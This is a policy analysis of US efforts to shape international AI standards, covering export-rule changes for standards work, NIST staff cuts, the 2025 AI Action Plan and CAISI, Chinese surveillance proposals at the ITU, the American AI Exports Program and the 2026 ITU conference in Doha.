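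- On September 9, 2022, it extended the permission to many other listed organizations and added some software and encryption technology. The work had to be intended to lead to a published standard.
- On July 18, 2024, it removed qualifying standards work from the export rules altogether. The change also covers work on standards that are already published, such as testing whether products comply.

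The 2020 rule solved only part of the problem because Huawei was not the only listed company in standards bodies. BIS noted that participants' company affiliations are generally not known, so an American engineer might not know whether a listed company was taking part. American companies stopped sharing information in some legitimate standards work, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet.

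The White House cited the 2022 revision as an example of removing barriers, but the revision also fell short because it did not cover organizations that BIS had listed under certain other provisions. BIS had added more than 400 of these organizations since June 2020. Six commenters told BIS that the controls were still discouraging participation. One expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

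These commenters had an interest in looser rules, but BIS agreed with them even though it had to admit that its earlier fix was inadequate. It concluded that the danger of losing American participation "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology in standards work. BIS reached that position more than five years after Huawei's listing. The exemption still does not cover every technology, so companies have to check what their engineers plan to share.

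### The 2024 roadmap and the programs after January 2025

In July 2024, the White House released a roadmap for carrying out the strategy. Its short-term actions were modest. Agencies would look for ways to do more early research and standards work, and track and evaluate existing education grants and international agreements. Its longer-term aims included stable research funding and rewards for agencies that take part in standards work.

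The accompanying examples were more concrete. The National Science Foundation had changed its grant guide to encourage researchers to help develop standards. The State Department had started a project to increase the representation of like-minded countries and help participating countries adopt international standards. NIST would set up the Center of Excellence.

The center has survived the change of administration. NIST (2024) announced in October that ASTM International would lead it under a five-year agreement. The award provides up to $6 million for the first two years and up to $3 million for each of the next three (Leaman 2025, *Center of Excellence for Advancing Standardization for Critical and Emerging Technologies*). The later payments depend on available funds and satisfactory performance.

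The center, now called ASCET, held a workshop for nearly 200 people in May 2025 and launched an online information hub in January 2026, according to ASTM International (2026). In March it published a survey of AI standards that recommended, among other things, benchmarks for factuality and trustworthiness. *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (Evans and Leaman, 2026) reports that the center's introductory training modules were still in development in June 2026. The center has made information easier to find, but it is too early to say whether it has put more American experts on committees.

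NIST has also started a program that uses a funding increase from fiscal year 2023 to support its staff's proposals for standards work on emerging technologies.

The international programs have fared less well. USAID stopped running foreign aid programs in July 2025, and the State Department took over those that remained. It is unclear whether any standards training survived. The US-EU information mechanism was weak from the start. According to the United States Studies Centre, some critics called it little more than an agreement to exchange emails "when it is considered useful." Its current status is also unclear. In June 2026 Evans and Leaman listed EU regulations that drive European standards as a concern for American companies, alongside Chinese investment and influence.

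NIST has lost many of the people who do this work. In March 2025, current and former officials told Defense One that firings and travel restrictions would help China (*Future of US digital security in jeopardy due to White House attacks*, 2025). One NIST official argued that advocacy for standards has to happen in person. The officials were unnamed, and some were defending their own agency, but the later job losses were large.

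By early 2026, NIST had lost more than 700 positions since January 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Its Information Technology Laboratory had lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. The lab's director said that emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would still get adequate resources. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that NIST also planned to limit noncitizen researchers to three-year stays, which could disrupt the measurement research that standards depend on.

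So far, the cuts have not reduced NIST's recorded work on AI standards. It prepared detailed comments on 18 SC 42 drafts and project proposals in fiscal year 2025, up from nine the year before, according to the Department of Commerce's annual reports. The increase fits the director's promise to protect priority subjects. But the fiscal year ended in September 2025, so the figures do not show whether NIST can sustain this work with a smaller staff.

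## The 2025 AI Action Plan: what it changed and what followed

NIST was already losing staff when the White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and gave the agency more standards work. Under the plan, diplomats would argue for American positions in international bodies, and companies would spread American standards abroad by exporting complete AI systems. The three earlier documents had relied mainly on getting more Americans into standards committees with better proposals.

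### Three complaints, one of them about China

The passage on international bodies is short. Its heading is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies," and the full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The White House names six bodies that have proposed AI frameworks or strategies: the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet domain names. It has three complaints about their efforts:

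- Some advocate burdensome regulations.
- Some offer vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values.
- Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance have influenced some of them.

Only the last complaint concerns China. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, so in those bodies the first two complaints apply to American allies and earlier American policy. For example, the G7 issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 with US support.

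The passage also mixes AI governance with technical standards. Of the six bodies, only the ITU writes technical standards as a main part of its work. The White House does not mention ISO or the IEC, whose joint subcommittee SC 42 has produced dozens of AI standards. Weakening the codes of conduct on the list would not by itself change SC 42's drafts.

The AI Action Plan's only recommendation on international standards is that the State and Commerce departments use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The recommendation sets no budget, deadline or measure of success, and it does not address the costs that keep companies out of standards committees, a major concern of the 2023 strategy.

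Most of the other standards work in the plan is domestic, and the White House uses the word "standards" for several different things.

| What the White House wants | Who leads | What kind of standard this is |
|---|---|---|
| National standards for AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture | NIST | Possibly voluntary consensus standards, depending on who approves them |
| Technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense and intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST | Government specifications written with industry |
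| A standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence | An internal government rule |
| Standards and practices for teams that respond to AI incidents | NIST, with industry | Guidance that could feed into a consensus standard |
| Security requirements and standards for exported AI packages | The Commerce Department, with other agencies | Conditions on a deal |

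The White House also writes that open models, which anyone can download and modify, could become "global standards" in parts of business and research. Here "standard" means a widely used product.

Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's 2024 plan treats that framework as a guide for its international work, so the edits could also change what American experts promote in committees.

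### CAISI's part in standards

The Commerce Department had created CAISI seven weeks before the plan by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. The department asked the center to help industry develop voluntary standards, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and work with NIST toward US dominance of international AI standards.

Most of the tasks the Action Plan gives CAISI involve testing. According to AGORA, the center is to evaluate leading American models for national security risks, look for backdoors and other vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems, help agencies run their own evaluations, and hold at least two meetings a year on evaluation methods. This is the kind of pre-standardization research that NIST found lacking in 2024, and it may be CAISI's most useful contribution. CAISI has no vote in SC 42 because ANSI holds the American seat.

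Some of the tests would be hard to turn into international standards. The White House asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship." An American agency might want to know this before buying a model, but the SC 42 committee, which includes China, is unlikely to approve a test described in those terms, and other countries might see it as partisan. CAISI would have a better chance with a general method for detecting political censorship in any model, including American ones.

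### What Chinese companies proposed at the ITU

The complaint about facial recognition has a basis in leaked documents reported in December 2019. According to the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, they showed Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* identifies three of the companies as the telecom equipment maker ZTE, the security camera maker Dahua, and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

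The aim was at least partly technical. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) describes standards that would let different companies' surveillance products work together. A city that buys cameras from one company and face-matching software from another needs something like this, and a common format can help smaller suppliers compete. Human rights campaigners objected that the proposals read more like policy recommendations, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). A text that recommended uses for facial recognition, or listed the personal details a system should store, would go well beyond compatibility. Axios also connected the proposals to China's use of surveillance against its Uighur minority.

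ITU standards are voluntary, but experts told the Financial Times that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt them as policy. China had agreed to supply many of these countries with infrastructure and surveillance technology. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, said African states tend to accept what China and the ITU put forward because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. ITU standards could therefore matter more in such countries than in the United States.

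A Chinese camera maker would have good reason to choose the ITU even without instructions from Beijing, although the choice may look like the steering that the White House alleged in 2023. European and North American companies participate heavily in IEEE and other bodies, as Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* notes, and the ITU gives China more leverage.

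The White House's wording is fairly careful. It accuses the companies of "attempting to shape" standards, and the 2019 documents support that. However, a proposal does not prove that the text was adopted, let alone that a government made it binding. The passage names no company, standard or date, and the best-known evidence was more than five years old when the White House published the plan.

Diplomatic advocacy also solves only part of the problem. Diplomats can help with ITU texts that have policy implications, but most drafts take the fast track, where stopping a bad draft requires an engineer who reads it in time and can explain what is wrong with it.

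### Exporting standards with the products

The White House gives its reasoning for the export route in the plan's introduction: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (reproduced in *Noteworthy*, 2025, an annotated version of the plan by the Washington think tank CNAS). It wants to offer the full American "technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It argues that countries that cannot buy the stack will turn to America's rivals.

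Suppose a foreign health ministry buys an American AI package. Its engineers learn to run it, its hospitals arrange their data to suit it, and its officials write the next tender around features they already know. Other suppliers then have to match those features. If enough countries do the same, a standards committee may approve what everyone already uses. This is most plausible for protocols, such as those that connect AI agents to other software, because changing a protocol means changing every product built on it.

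The argument is weaker for rules about safety, testing and management. European governments and companies buy a lot of American technology, yet the European Union writes its own AI rules. A ministry can run American models on American chips and still require its suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Market share also lacks the legal weight that WTO rules give to international standards.

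Buyers may also resist. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes the plan as seeking to create dependence on American technology and treating partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line. A government worried about dependence has a reason to demand common standards, which make it easier to change suppliers.

The Commerce Department built the export program in stages:

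- On October 21, 2025, it launched the program under Executive Order 14320, which President Trump had signed on the day the plan came out, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.
- On April 1, 2026, it asked companies to form consortia and propose packages that they could sell abroad on an ongoing basis. The call excluded Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).
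- By the close of the call on June 30, it had received 78 applications, a total published in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).
- On November 16, it named the first 33 consortia, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence." President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that US documents would use this term for AI, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026).

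The chosen consortia get priority in government-to-government talks, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. US officials will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from what the US Department of Commerce calls a "menu."

The White House named standards as part of the stack in July 2025, but the program does not require a package to include them. The required layers are hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. Even so, Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt said the program would help ensure that global AI infrastructure rests on American "technology, standards, and values," according to the International Trade Administration. But a consortium can qualify without committing to any particular consensus standard or sending anyone to a standards committee. Commerce could easily change this by asking each consortium to list the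 standards its package follows and to favor those that other suppliers can also use.

Industry interest is strong. Commerce official David Fogel said the department had received three times as many applications as it expected, according to IANS (2026), in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. But sellers' interest is weak evidence that the program changes what foreigners buy. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

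Commerce has also loosened the full-stack idea by letting companies apply for support on single deals without offering every layer, starting November 30, 2026, as Stan reported. This makes sense for buyers who need only one part, but a country that runs an American application on other hardware adopts less of the American system. By early December, the program had a list of approved packages and was accepting applications for a second round. Commerce had named the first consortia less than three weeks earlier, so it was too early to expect any effect on standards.

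### China's plan and the reactions to the American one

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan backs standards work in the ITU, ISO and IEC. According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, China wants a consensus-based framework anchored in the United Nations, with coordination on risk testing, incident response and transparency. The United States wants an alliance built around American infrastructure, norms and technologies.

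The Chinese approach has an advantage with countries that do not want to choose a side, because it supports bodies in which they already have votes. It also suits China, which has been gaining posts in those bodies for years. Some of the subjects, including incident response and transparency, are also in the top tier of NIST's 2024 plan for standardization, so the two countries' experts could work on the same drafts even while their governments promote rival visions.

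China also proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025. Even if it never wrote a standard, its members could use it to agree on positions before votes in the ITU or ISO.

American reactions to the White House's plan were mixed. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, supported the plan in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* and highlighted its call to counter Chinese influence in governance forums. The Atlantic Council also called that goal "good and welcome," but criticized how the plan treats partners.

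Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* was more skeptical. It called the administration's attitude to international bodies inconsistent and potentially hostile, and argued that the United States seemed more annoyed by burdensome regulations and codes of conduct than by Chinese influence. The passage supports this reading, since two of its three complaints have nothing to do with China.

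Critics also object that the administration wanted more influence in international bodies while withdrawing staff and support from them. The staffing part of this objection is strong, given the job losses at NIST. According to IANS, officials also warned in July 2026 that the Commerce and State departments, which lead both the advocacy and the export work, had too few people for their growing commercial diplomacy.

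In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations that his administration considered hostile or wasteful, but the country stayed in the main standards bodies. The ITU was not on the list, and ANSI continued to represent the United States in ISO and the IEC. This policy is coherent, but it may lose votes, because a country that loses an American-funded program in one organization may be less willing to support an American proposal in another.

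Trump took a similar position at the United Nations in September 2026, when he called international control of AI a "globalist scheme," according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reported. The panel has two American and two Chinese members. Standards committees could draw on its findings, though the panel does not write standards itself, and the United States has given up some of its standing to object to those findings.

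### The ITU conference in Doha

The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to elect leaders and set priorities, was the clearest test of American diplomacy in a standards body after the plan. It opened in Doha on November 9, 2026.

The United States did well in the ITU elections. Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term unopposed with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Seizo Onoe of Japan will lead the standardization bureau, and the United States won seats on the ITU Council and the Radio Regulations Board. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) attributes these results to cooperation between Europe and the Trump administration despite their strained relations. Alexander is a former US official who managed the end of American oversight of ICANN, and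 so has a stake in the American approach to internet governance, but the results are not in dispute.

China also won seats on both governing bodies. Elected officials can set priorities and run the organization fairly, but members and study groups propose and approve the standards. Chinese companies' large share of contributions does not depend on who wins elections.

The United States had a harder task with *Resolution 214*, the ITU's 2022 resolution on AI. The original text drew on two proposals, one from the United States and Canada and one from Europe, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. In 2026 the United States proposed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," remove references to shared concerns, and bar ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. The other five proposed amendments were modest,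 including a joint one from China, India and Vietnam.

The American amendments address the Action Plan's objection to burdensome regulation, but they could make its objection to surveillance harder to address. If the ITU can write technical standards for cameras and face-matching software but cannot work on ethics, delegates have less basis for opposing a surveillance proposal on human rights grounds, while the Chinese companies' technical proposals could go ahead as before.

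Governments reached agreement by November 27. Their priorities include secure and compatible AI, support for international AI standards, and help for developing countries in building AI skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts (CircleID, *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*). The ITU restricted the provisional text to authorized users, so outsiders could not immediately check whether any of the American wording remained.
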